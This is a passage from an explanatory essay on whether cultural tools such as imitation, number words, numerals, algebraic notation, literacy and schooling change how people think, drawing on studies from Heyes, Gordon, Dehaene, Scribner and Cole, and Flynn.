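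Nichols and colleagues think that Heyes exaggerates her differences with the middle position. Tomasello had already written that the human ability to share goals and attention changed how people think about the entire world, yet she presents rival theories as being about what people think, not how they think. They also complain that she neglects joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to something together, and breaks social life down into stimuli and responses. Some of the dispute is therefore about emphasis, and the rest is an empirical question about how specialised the inherited preparation for social learning is.

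Imitation and mindreading are so useful that one might expect genes to have taken over some of the work of building them. Heyes has looked for signs of this, such as children learning faster under natural conditions than under unnatural ones, and has found none. She argues that these gadgets have to keep up with gestures, rituals and social roles that change too fast for genes. Brown doubts that gadgets could keep up either. People can see how a bow works and change one part of it, but they see much less of how a mental mechanism works, and it is closely connected to the rest of the mind and body. Brown therefore expects gadgets to evolve about as slowly as genetic traits. This would not refute Heyes's evidence about childhood, but it would remove her explanation for why gadgets stayed cultural. It would also make any loop of improvement that ran through them slow.

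### Did gadgets spread with the groups that had them?

Heyes also proposes that mental mechanisms came to work well through cultural group selection. For example, if the members of one group can copy whole-body movements more accurately than their neighbours can, they dance, stalk animals and throw spears better, and cooperate more closely. Their group then attracts more members or splits into more new groups, and their way of imitating becomes more common.

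Morin points out that literacy did not spread by group selection. At most four civilisations invented writing independently. The Egyptian, Sumerian and Maya states all collapsed, but writing outlived the fall of Egypt because other peoples had already adopted the alphabet that began there. Until recently only a small minority could read, so whole societies did not become literate together. If literacy is the best model for the older gadgets, it counts against the idea that they spread by group selection.

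Morin thinks Heyes could respond in two ways. She could claim that ideas crossed group boundaries less easily in the distant past, but he thinks few anthropologists would accept this, because people often married outside their group. Or she could broaden "group selection" to include one group copying another, which in his view would leave the theory with very little content. Heyes accepts both options, but adds that she is no expert on group selection and prefers to defend cultural selection in general. She argues for it by elimination. A mechanism that does its job well must owe its design to genetic selection, intelligent design or cultural selection. She thinks the evidence rules out genetic selection as the main source. Inventors have deliberately designed writing systems, as Morin emphasises, but she knows of nobody who has tried to design the human ability to imitate or read minds.

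Heyes's argument is only as strong as her case against genetic selection, which is much more convincing for imitation than for language. Morin's argument about group selection is stronger than hers, but it concerns how cognitive gadgets spread between people. Children could learn to imitate as Heyes describes even if group selection played no part in that spread.

On All Souls College's *Professor Cecilia Heyes* page, Heyes says she is now extending her theory of cognitive gadgets to motivation and value, including what people want and care about. Her 2025 papers listed by the University of Oxford deal with paranoia and theories of consciousness, not group selection.

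### What better learners would change

Henrich's model, which Heyes doesn't use, can illustrate how much a better way of learning might matter. Suppose that, for some craft, a better way of imitating or teaching lowers α, the typical learner's shortfall, from 8 to 7 times β, the scatter among learners. The break-even number of learners falls from 1,674 to 616, so a population of 1,000 that was losing the craft starts to improve it. The same change would help with every other skill that people learn in this way, so it would improve the process by which skills improve. More accurate copying could also reduce β, however. If α and β shrink in proportion, the break-even number stays the same and progress merely slows, because there are fewer lucky mistakes.

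Even if imitation and mindreading turn out to be instincts, some ways of learning are themselves learned. Reading is the clearest case, and another is the use of explicit rules about whom to copy, such as "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet". Heyes cites evidence that people learn such rules from others and that the rules vary between cultures. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

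*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (Buskell, 2020) describes a more specialised example, a three-year after-school course in Gujarat, India, in which students practise on an abacus until they can calculate with an imagined one. Priyanshi Somani, an expert in this method, won the 2010 Mental Calculation World Cup, where one task was to add ten ten-digit numbers, ten times over, in less than three minutes. Buskell uses the case to correct the metaphor of grist and mills, in which information is only material for a mechanism to process. Information can also build a new mechanism, as when the layout of the beads shapes how these students calculate long after they have put the abacus away.

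If Heyes is wrong about imitation and mindreading, genes would have supplied the abilities that first made culture possible, and the best-supported cultural additions, such as reading, would date from the last few thousand years. If she is right, people have been improving their means of learning for much longer, perhaps since population changes about 250,000 years ago. In that case, people could also lose those means, and Heyes warns that a war or an epidemic could destroy them along with the know-how itself. On either view, culture changed only some of the abilities people use to make improvements, because children still build every cognitive gadget with memory and associative learning that they inherit through their genes.

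## What do number words and written notation let people do?

Number words are a good test of what one cultural tool adds, because some languages have very few of them or none. Without counting, people can tell exactly how many things are in front of them only up to about three or four. Beyond that they rely on their rough number sense, and their errors grow with the quantity. Researchers measure these errors with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of people's answers divided by the true number. At a coefficient of 0.15, answers are typically off by about 1.5 for ten objects and about 3 for twenty.

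### Adults who don't count

The best-known studies are of the Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) reports how seven Pirahã adults did on eight tasks. In the easiest, Gordon laid out a row of batteries and participants had to make a matching row. They did well with two or three batteries but got only about three-quarters of the longer rows right. In harder versions, such as when Gordon's row pointed away from the participant, accuracy on the largest quantities fell to zero. The answers still centred on the right number, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, similar to that of college students when they estimate. Gordon took this as a rare case of language determining thought, in which people without words for four or five can't represent those quantities exactly.

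Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated some of these tasks with 14 adults, who matched balloons to spools of thread (*Number as a cognitive technology*, 2008).

| How the spools appeared | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced row, in view | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven groups, in view | 50 of 56 |
| Row at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| Row hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into a cup | 12 of 36 |

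Pirahã speakers failed when they had to keep track of a quantity across space or time, but hardly ever when they could put each balloon next to its spool. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse at this kind of matching because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. They also doubt that Pirahã has any number words, because when the researchers removed spools one by one from a set of ten, speakers used the word Gordon had translated as "one" for as many as six.

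So the Pirahã understood that with one extra balloon, the balloons no longer matched the spools. They may still have had no concept of "eight", because a person can pair balloons with spools without knowing the total.

Having a few number words doesn't solve the problem either. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, a language with words for one to five. The speakers used the word for five, literally "one hand", for anything from five to nine dots. They could compare sets of up to 80 dots, and roughly add two large sets, almost as well as ten French speakers. But they had trouble saying whether none, one or two dots remained after some disappeared from a small set. They were nearly always right if the set had started with fewer than four dots, but only about half the time if it had started with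 eight, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. Pica and colleagues think the Mundurukú mainly lack a counting routine, which pairs each object with the next word in a fixed sequence.

These peoples differ from the French in much more than vocabulary, and their daily lives may seldom call for an exact number. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), separated the effects of vocabulary and daily life by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. These "homesigners" communicated with their own gestures, but they had jobs and handled money. When they saw cards with up to three objects, they always held up the right number of fingers. With more than three, they were right 44% of the time. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and deaf users of American Sign Language did far better, because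 both groups could count.

The homesigners did know that a set has an exact size. In one task, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up the matching number of fingers, and then either stirred the objects or changed how many there were. After stirring, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When the number changed, they never repeated it, and they nearly always adjusted it in the right direction. They knew that the box held a definite new number of objects but had no reliable way of working out what it was.

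This is strong evidence against Gordon's claim in its original form. Number words let people remember an exact quantity, compare it with another and tell somebody else about it, but they don't seem to create the idea that one more or one fewer matters. It is still unknown whether anyone can think of "exactly seventeen" as a particular number without number words or a similar tool, because a person can pass most matching tasks without thinking of a particular number.

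The Tsimane' of Bolivia allow a finer comparison, because their language has words for large numbers but individuals differ in how high they can count. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Pitt and colleagues in which people who could count to about 20 seemed to switch from matching quantities exactly to estimating them once the quantity passed the highest number they could count to. They all spoke the same language, so a general difference between cultures can't explain the result. But people who trade more or spend longer at school might both count higher and match quantities better.

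Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a language with 20 number words, although an earlier description reported five or ten. The words refer to hands and feet, so the phrase for 20 means roughly "our feet are complete". All the participants who recited the numbers reached 20 and stopped there. On tasks that required exact numbers up to 20, the Awetý speakers' average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, with no reliable difference from Portuguese speakers on the tasks that both groups did. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also didn't test quantities above 20, so it can't show whether people remain accurate beyond the numbers they have words for.

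People can also use tools other than words to handle numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. The children used spatial strategies and did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne, though a spatial pattern is harder than a word to pass on to someone who isn't there. People also create number words when they need them. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that speakers of these languages in Amazonia have begun to improvise number expressions and borrow Spanish ones as trade and outside contact increase.

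### Multiplying with letters and with digits

Tallies, such as the notches on the Border Cave bone, need no number words, because each mark stands for one thing. But a herd of 347 sheep needs 347 marks, and nobody can tell 347 marks from 348 at a glance. Additive notations have separate signs for larger units, and the reader adds up their values. Roman numerals work like this, except in pairs such as IV, where the reader subtracts. With positional numerals, people can write any whole number using only nine digits and a zero to mark the empty places. Without the zero, 307 would look like 37.

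Multiplying 347 by 28 shows the differences. In Roman numerals, the calculation is easier with 40 written as XXXX instead of XL, which gives CCCXXXXVII times XXVIII. Each of the ten symbols in the first number has to be multiplied by each of the six in the second, so there are 60 small products. The table groups them.

| | XX | V | III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCC** | 6 M | 3 D | 9 C |
| **XXXX** | 8 C | 4 L | 12 X |
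| **V** | 2 L | XXV | 3 V |
| **II** | 4 X | 2 V | 6 I |

The total is 6 M, 3 D, 17 C, 6 L, 18 X, 6 V and 6 I. The calculator then trades smaller symbols for larger ones (five I for a V, two V for an X, and so on) and gets MMMMMMMMMDCCXVI, or 9,716.

With positional numerals, a person can multiply 347 by 28 by adding 8 × 347, which is 2,776, to 20 × 347, which is 6,940, to get 9,716. This takes six single-digit multiplications, a few carries and one addition. The zero in 6,940 keeps the other digits in their proper columns.

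| | Roman | Positional |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the two factors | 16 | 5 |
| Single-symbol products in this calculation | 60 | 6 |
| Products to memorise for the whole system | 21 | 36 |
| Symbols in the answer | 15 | 4 |

The third row leaves out multiplication by zero and one. This calculation uses only five of the 21 Roman products, such as X × V = L. Someone doing the calculation could shorten the work by multiplying whole groups at once, but they would need to know that three times two is six, which is part of the ordinary times table.

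Arithmetic with Roman numerals would be more fairly described as laborious than difficult. In 2008, Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth built computer models of addition and multiplication in Roman and positional notation. In their models, calculating with Roman numerals required less memory but many more steps of reading and writing, because the numerals contain more symbols. These results challenge the common view, repeated in *Non-Power Positional Number Representation Systems, Bijective Numeration, and the Mesoamerican Discovery* (2020), that arithmetic is very difficult in non-positional systems.

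Romans did their sums on a counting board. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* even says that no one did arithmetic with Roman numerals. The board had lines for ones, tens and hundreds, with spaces between them for fives and fifties. Two counters on the tens line and one in the fifties space made 70, which the user could write as LXX. An empty line served as a zero, so the board had a kind of place value that written Roman numerals lacked.

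The 60 products therefore exaggerate what Roman users were missing. Positional numerals let people calculate and record in the same notation, and on paper they could go back and find a mistake. But the early procedures were for a dust board, on which the calculator rubbed out and replaced digits, so this advantage came later than the numerals themselves. That may be one reason the new numerals took so long to catch on in Europe.

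Number words can also make a place-value system harder to learn. The English words "eleven" and "twelve" don't make it clear that the numbers contain a ten, and "fourteen" puts the four before the ten, the reverse of the order in "14". *A solid base for scaling up* (Pelland, Greenhill and colleagues, 2025) introduces a review of many experiments. The reviewers conclude that people learn a system more easily if its words make the base clear, but add that it is hard to separate the effect of the words from the way families and schools teach them.

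### An abacus in the head

Some abacus users can calculate without the frame by picturing it, as the students in Gujarat learned to do. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes how Hatano and colleagues tested for this mental image by having 54 operators of different skill levels remember digits while doing a second task. The more skilled the operators were, the less a spoken task disturbed them and the more a visual one did. People who remember digits by silently repeating them should show the opposite pattern. In a study of 38 people, Frank and Barner concluded that users store the imagined abacus as a series of columns, each with its own detail. This would suit abacus arithmetic, since each column stands for one digit and a carry usually changes only the next column.

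Abacus training clearly teaches people a new way to calculate, but it is much less certain whether it also improves memory for other purposes. Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children*, compared 90 Ghanaian schoolchildren who took abacus lessons with 100 who didn't, and found that visuospatial memory improved in the trained group. But they didn't assign the children at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive training using the abacus* reports that, among 33 university students, those who trained for 90 minutes a day over 20 days improved on tests of verbal and visuospatial memory. Holding beads in mind is a visuospatial memory task, so some of these gains may come from practice at something very similar to the test.

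### Letters for unknown numbers

Early algebra was written mostly in words. In the ninth century, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi posed a famous problem: a square and ten of its roots make 39, so what is the root? He told readers to halve the number of roots to get 5, multiply 5 by itself to get 25, add 39 to get 64, take the square root to get 8, and subtract 5 to get the answer, 3. Readers could learn the method from this example but had to work out which numbers would change in the next problem.

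In 1591 François Viète used letters for the known quantities as well as the unknown ones. René Descartes's *Geometry* of 1637 established much of the modern style, with x and y for unknowns, a and b for known quantities, and raised numerals for powers. Al-Khwarizmi's problem then becomes one case of x² + bx = c. Adding (b/2)² to both sides turns the left side into (x + b/2)², so the positive solution is

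x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2

With b = 10 and c = 39, this gives 3 again. The formula works for every problem of the same form, and people can check each step using the rules for moving symbols, without picturing any squares. Descartes also described curves by equations, so people could find where a line meets a circle by solving a quadratic equation like this one.

In 1911 the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued that good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and frees it for harder problems. Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, went further in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award in 1979. He argued that good notation also suggests new ideas, because the form of an expression in one problem can point to a useful expression in another. Exponents are an example. Dividing a³ by a gives a², and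 dividing again gives a¹. If the pattern continues, the next terms are a⁰, which must be 1, and a⁻¹, which must be 1/a. Writing powers as numbers suggests this extension to zero and negative exponents, even though multiplying a by itself minus one times has no meaning.

Whitehead and Iverson offered arguments and examples, not experiments. A notation that helps with one task can also hinder another. In *What is the point of a base system?*, Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez (2025) compare 0.375 × 0.16 with the same problem in fractions, 3/8 × 4/25. The fractions are much easier to multiply, giving 3/50. But the decimals are easier to add, because 0.375 + 0.16 is 0.535, while the fractions need a common denominator.

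### How algebra produced the decimal point

*When bases clash* (Bender, 2025) describes number bases as both a result and a tool of cultural evolution. Historians can trace both roles in decimal fractions, which extend place value to tenths and hundredths to the right of the units. According to Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez, decimal fractions took centuries to develop and depended on notation from algebra, even though the extension looks trivial.

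Al-Khwarizmi introduced the nine digits and zero to the Arabic-speaking world in about 820. In 952 al-Uqlidisi wrote digits past the units place, but only in a few calculations where he repeatedly halved a number or added a tenth. In about 1150 al-Samaw'al had a table for algebra in which each column stood for a power of the unknown, including what are now called negative powers. If the unknown is ten, the columns stand for hundreds, tens, units, tenths and hundredths. Al-Samaw'al used this to approximate roots more and more closely, and then applied it to ordinary arithmetic. By about 1429 al-Kashi was writing whole numbers and decimal fractions in a single notation with a mark between them.

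Something similar happened in Europe, where Leonardo of Pisa explained the new numerals in 1202. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Nicolas Chuquet and Rafael Bombelli began to write the powers of an unknown as numerals. Simon Stevin wrote 2x² + 3x as 2(2)+3(1), with circles instead of brackets, and in 1585 he used the same signs for decimals, writing 32.57 as 32(0)5(1)7(2). He seems not to have noticed that a single mark after the units would be enough.

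Most people had little reason to adopt decimals until John Napier's tables of logarithms appeared in the early seventeenth century. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 347 by 28 using the base-ten tables that Henry Briggs later produced, a person adds their logarithms, 2.5403 and 1.4472, to get 3.9875, then looks up the number with that logarithm, which is about 9,716. Astronomy required a lot of arithmetic, and Pierre-Simon Laplace said that logarithms had "doubled the life of the astronomer". Exponents then became part of the usual definition of place value, in which 347 is 3 × 10² + 4 × 10¹ + 7 × 10⁰.

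So notation did help people to invent notation. Al-Samaw'al's algebraic table gave him a way to write decimals, and Stevin borrowed the signs for powers that earlier algebraists had developed. In Mesoudi and Thornton's terms this is recombination, and it improved the improver at least by giving later inventors more parts to work with. Whether it also made them better at inventing is harder to tell. About 600 years passed between al-Khwarizmi's numerals and al-Kashi's decimals, and about 380 between Leonardo's numerals and Stevin's decimals, but two cases are too few to show a trend, and al-Samaw'al generalized al-Uqlidisi's idea only after about 200 years. People also wanted better notation for roots, commerce and astronomy, and existing symbols could not have given them those reasons to look for it.

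## What does learning to read change in the brain and in reasoning?

Numerals and algebra are specialised kinds of writing, and writing is the clearest case of a cultural tool that changes the brain. Heyes points out that writing is too recent for genes for reading to have evolved, and that few people used it for most of its history. *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (Huettig and Mishra, 2014) reports that as late as 1840, about 40% of people marrying in England signed the certificate with a mark such as an X because they couldn't write.

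Yet the brain seems to have a region ready for reading. In skilled readers of every script, the same patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area, and damage to it impairs reading.

### How the brain makes room for print

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this by neuronal recycling, the hypothesis that a new skill such as reading takes over brain tissue that already does something similar and can still change. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, lists three features that make this patch suitable: it favours whatever a person is looking at directly, it lies in a part of the brain that can recognise a thing despite changes in its appearance, and it has direct connections to language areas.

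Those connections exist in children who can't yet read, and even in infants. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, suggest that the connections evolved because people were already linking sights to language when they named objects or watched a speaker's lips. That would explain why the area is in much the same place in everyone, but it is still a hypothesis.

If reading reuses older brain systems, learners should have to overcome some of those systems' tendencies. One is to treat mirror images as the same thing, which is usually sensible because a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. Learners of the Latin alphabet have to stop doing this, or they will confuse b with d. Illiterate adults have more trouble than readers in telling mirror images apart. In *A cultural side effect*, Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014) looked for a drawback of this training by asking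 people to answer "same" when they saw a picture and its mirror image. They concluded that learning to read interferes with identifying familiar objects.

Recycling leaves the inherited hardware as it was, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

### Scanning people who never learned to read

Most adults who can't read also never went to school, so comparing them with readers can't separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. To separate the two, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 31 had learned to read at school as children, and 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults.

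The researchers first checked that everyone could follow the tasks. Spoken instructions to do a sum or press a button produced similar brain activity in every group. Written instructions produced as much of this activity as spoken ones did in good readers, but none in the illiterate group.

The better people read, the more strongly their visual word form area responded to strings of letters. Reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the differences between people in this response. The response rose steeply with a little reading skill and then levelled off. In readers, written sentences also activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language. At the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, better readers responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, as one might expect after years of following lines of text.

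Nearly all these effects also appeared in people who learned to read as adults. They read more slowly than people who had gone to school, and the Brazilians among them used a wider network across both hemispheres.

In the visual word form area, readers also responded less strongly to faces than illiterate people from a similar social background. The reduction was modest and appeared only in the cortex some distance around the spots that responded most strongly to faces. Still, Dehaene and colleagues raised the possibility that people become worse at recognising faces as they become better readers.

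This idea has not held up well. Huettig and Mishra point out that the study had only ten illiterate participants, with an average age of 53, and that some of them had already attended literacy classes. A larger study by Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019), scanned more than 90 adults in northern India, who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate (the number comes from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019). Readers' brains responded to faces, houses and tools at least as strongly as those of people who couldn't read. Readers' responses to text and to faces were also more alike, which suggests that the brain adds reading to older visual abilities without displacing them.

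The age at which people learned to read doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Dehaene and colleagues found the weaker face response mainly in people who had learned as children, and Hervais-Adelman and colleagues' conclusion is also about learning in childhood.

Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* compared 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same background. The better readers were better at recognising things, even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability and test-taking experience. Babies already process faces mainly in the right hemisphere at a few months old. For this reason, Rossion and Lochy (2021), in *Is human face recognition lateralized to the right*, found little if any support for the argument that reading pushes face recognition there.

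Studies that follow the same people over time show the effects of reading better than comparisons between readers and non-readers, who may differ in unmeasured ways. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. Chyl, Gentile and colleagues, in *Early reading skills and the ventral occipito-temporal cortex organization*, describe how such imaging has changed the recycling hypothesis. Small areas with a weak preference for objects or faces appear to keep it while gaining a stronger response to written words. It is still fair to call this recycling, but too strong to say that reading takes over these areas.

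Learning to read can change adult brains as well. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found that when illiterate Indian adults learned to read, the link between activity in the visual cortex and activity in structures deep in the brain changed.

It is also unclear how specialised the visual word form area is. Ghuman and colleagues say researchers agree that it responds more to words than to other visual stimuli, but still disagree about whether it represents written words specifically or performs a more general function that reading depends on. *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* (2025) concludes that the area contains some neurons that respond to written language and others that respond to speech. Nobody yet knows whether the latter already responded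 to speech before the person learned to read.

### Hearing the sounds inside words

Learning to read an alphabet makes people aware of the individual sounds in words. A fluent speaker can say "pin" and "pot" without noticing that they start with the same sound. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues tested 30 illiterate Portuguese adults and 30 who had learned to read after the age of 15. Participants had to add a sound to the start of a word or remove one, for example turning "purso" into "urso". When the answer was a real word, people could find it by searching their memory for something similar, so made-up answers such as "palcaho" were a better test. Illiterate people got 19% of these right, and those who had learned to read late got 72%.

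Illiterate people have difficulty mainly with single sounds and do better at recognising rhymes and syllables. A very short reading course can be enough to overcome this difficulty. Huettig and Mishra describe elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had taken reading lessons for at most a month during the Second World War. More than 40 years later, they still did well on tasks involving single sounds, while those who had not taken the lessons did badly.

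The important thing is learning an alphabet, not learning to read in general. Readers of Chinese who had never learned an alphabet did about as badly as illiterate people. The script also affects which parts of the brain readers rely on. In *The Nature of a Writing System Shapes the Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms*, Taylor, Jowett and colleagues (2026) taught 24 adults two invented scripts, one whose symbols stood for sounds and one whose symbols were linked to sounds arbitrarily. After two weeks, the alphabetic script produced more activity in a pathway that connects print to sound, while the arbitrary script produced more in a pathway lower in the brain.

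Literacy's effect on how the brain handles ordinary listening is less certain. In the 2010 study, an area that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in good readers as in illiterate people. *How does literacy affect speech processing?* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did not find this stronger response when Indian participants simply listened to speech, but it did find that readers had stronger connections between areas for speech sounds and areas for the movements of handwriting. The University of Zurich's *Understanding of Speech* suggests that learning to write may therefore matter too.

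The result may depend on the task. Nucci, Cotosck and colleagues (2026) studied older adults in São Paulo in *Literacy modulates engagement of the right inferior frontal gyrus in phonological processing*. Petrova (2026), in *How learning to read alters the brain's approach to spoken language*, reports that only those with formal literacy training used a particular region on the right side of the brain when they had to identify isolated speech sounds. Morais gave people a similar task, and following a conversation doesn't require picking out single sounds.

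### Did writing make people more logical?

Some scholars have claimed much more for literacy. In the 1960s, Jack Goody and Ian Watt argued that writing encourages critical thinking because it preserves what people say. Walter Ong argued that writing turns language into something people can examine. According to the psychologist David Olson, readers learn to find meaning in the text itself, so they can draw a conclusion from a sentence without asking whether the sentence is true. Critics call this picture a "great divide" between oral and literate thought. It also influenced policy. In 1965 the head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, called for faster literacy programmes to overcome deep psychological differences between oral and literate people.

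The most famous evidence comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who in 1931 and 1932 compared illiterate villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia with people who had some education and were taking part in the new collective farms and schools. In one task he showed people a glass, a saucepan, a bottle and a pair of spectacles and asked which didn't belong. One illiterate man kept the spectacles because a cook with bad eyes would need them, and rejected the bottle because it held vodka, which he considered harmful. When Luria's team explained that the glass, saucepan and bottle were all vessels, he still kept the spectacles. People with only a year or two of schooling easily switched to grouping by category.

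Luria also used syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. He told people that cotton grows well in hot, dry places and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. A typical answer was that, going by Luria's words, it shouldn't, but that one would have to know what the spring was like. The speaker drew the right inference but refused to treat a stranger's two statements as all there was to know about England.

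An arithmetic problem had the same effect. Luria said that one town was 20 kilometres away and a second was four times closer, although everyone knew that the second was really farther away. One man protested that he had never studied and couldn't solve such a problem. When he heard it again, he divided 20 by four and got five.

Luria concluded that illiterate people reasoned very well about practical matters but had difficulty with problems unrelated to their experience. But his comparison can't show that reading made the difference, because the more literate groups also had more schooling and a different way of life.

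Luria's conflicting accounts of his optical illusion tests are another reason for caution. In the book he published decades later, he claimed that illiterate villagers saw far fewer illusions than educated people, and he had once telegraphed a colleague that the Uzbeks had no illusions at all. But in 1934 he wrote that nearly everyone he tested saw the illusions "just as we do". Kurt Koffka, the psychologist who ran those tests, disagreed with Luria about the results. Luria's syllogism results have better support. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of the psychologist Michael Cole's laboratory, reports that unschooled people elsewhere were also more likely to treat hypothetical questions as questions of fact.

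### Readers who never went to school

To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read it. They learned it without schools or professional teachers, and used it mainly for letters, accounts and lists of gifts brought to funerals.

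Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, gave tests and questionnaires to more than 700 Vai adults. Some tasks resembled those that Olson and others had used as evidence that literacy promotes abstract thought. Years of schooling improved people's scores, as in earlier research, but knowing the Vai script did not. So they watched how readers used the script and designed new tasks that called for the same skills.

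| Task | How readers of the Vai script did |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects and reasoning from statements | No better than non-readers |
| Saying what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Slightly better |
| Explaining a board game to someone who didn't know it | Much better |
| Understanding slow speech with gaps between words | No better |
| Understanding slow speech with gaps between syllables | Better, but only if they were advanced readers |

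The board-game result fits what letter-writers practise. Vai letter-writers usually begin by saying what the letter is about, and those who could read the script explained the game the same way, saying first that it was a race between two people. They did this both face to face and when dictating a letter.

The speech tasks are an even more precise test. The Vai script has a character for each syllable, but it doesn't mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, and it leaves no spaces between words. To make sense of a letter they receive, readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they hear words. Listening to syllables separated by gaps and joining them into words takes almost the same skill, and advanced readers were better at it. When the gaps fell between whole words, listeners didn't have to assemble the words, and readers had no advantage.

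These results are strong evidence against the idea that literacy by itself makes people think more abstractly. On every task, including the board game, some people who couldn't read did as well as those who could. Scribner and Cole also found that illiterate people's trouble with syllogisms depended on the content. Many got stuck on a problem with the premise that every house in Liberia was built of iron, because they knew it was false. They did much better with a problem about the colour of stones on the moon, because they had no fixed beliefs about it.

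There are good reasons to doubt that the Vai findings apply to all literacy. Vai readers had few uses for their script, and writing an occasional letter may not affect thinking as much as reading and arguing about books every day. Scribner and Cole accepted this, and predicted that skills would become more general as people used writing for more purposes. They also predicted that analysing a text might teach people to reason about language in a way that memorising it would not. Huettig and Mishra also doubt that literacy can be completely separated from schooling, since learning any script involves some instruction.

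More recent work doesn't settle the matter. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* describes a study that included people who had taught themselves to read and people who had gone to school but couldn't read. The study found that literacy itself affected working memory. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* (2025) looked at older adults in India who had less than a year of education on average. Those who couldn't read did worse in every cognitive domain, largely regardless of how much schooling they had. But literate people may also have had better jobs, more money and more stimulating lives, any of which could protect the mind in old age.

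### Writing as a public record

Scribner and Cole complained that researchers confused what literacy had done over history with what it does to a person who learns to read. Goody made a similar distinction in 1987, objecting that tests of individuals miss the effects of literacy on society as a whole.

Goody and Watt argue that once a claim is on paper, its author can't quietly change it, and a stranger can compare it with another claim and notice a contradiction. Their argument doesn't require readers to have better brains. In a Vai village, a family has to return the gifts that guests bring to a funeral, so a written list can settle an argument about who gave what, even for relatives who can't read it. One Vai Muslim association had also adopted a written constitution.

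The Vai study couldn't measure benefits of this kind, because readers and non-readers lived in the same villages and shared the benefits. Comparing whole societies wouldn't solve the problem, since societies with a lot of writing differ from others in many other ways. Huettig and Mishra say there is no good alternative to comparing readers with non-readers. That is right for claims about minds, but claims about the effects of records have to rest on historical evidence, without control groups.

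Records could still help culture accumulate, because a written method can outlast everyone who knows it. This could help a small population like those in Henrich's model keep a difficult skill. But a book is probably a poor substitute for an expert in a craft such as weaving.

Scribner and Cole asked adults to recall folk stories and found that readers and non-readers remembered them equally well. The result gave no sign that people who rely on writing stop using their memories, as Socrates feared in Plato's account.

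Written records make criticism possible, but people don't always use them for it. In a 2001 Gallup poll, half of Americans said they believed in extrasensory perception, although the philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought that societies without writing were especially prone to magical beliefs.

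## Did schooling make whole populations better at abstract reasoning?

Schooling, unlike literacy alone, improved Vai adults' scores on abstract tasks. If schools have this effect on individuals, whole populations should have improved during the twentieth century, when far more children went to school and stayed there longer. Average scores on intelligence tests did rise over the century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s.

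Publishers scale an IQ test so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. When they revise the test, they set the average of a new sample back to 100, which hides any rise in performance. Flynn found the rise by looking at people who had taken both an old and a new version. They usually scored higher on the old one, because its average was set by an earlier generation that had done worse.

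*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports an average rise in IQ scores of three points per decade on whole tests, about two on tests of vocabulary and other acquired knowledge, and three to four on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A typical fluid test shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and people work out which shape completes the pattern.

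A gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to 30 points in a century. By the standards of 2000, the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Nobody believes that half the population of 1900 was intellectually disabled, so the scores can't mean quite the same thing in both years.

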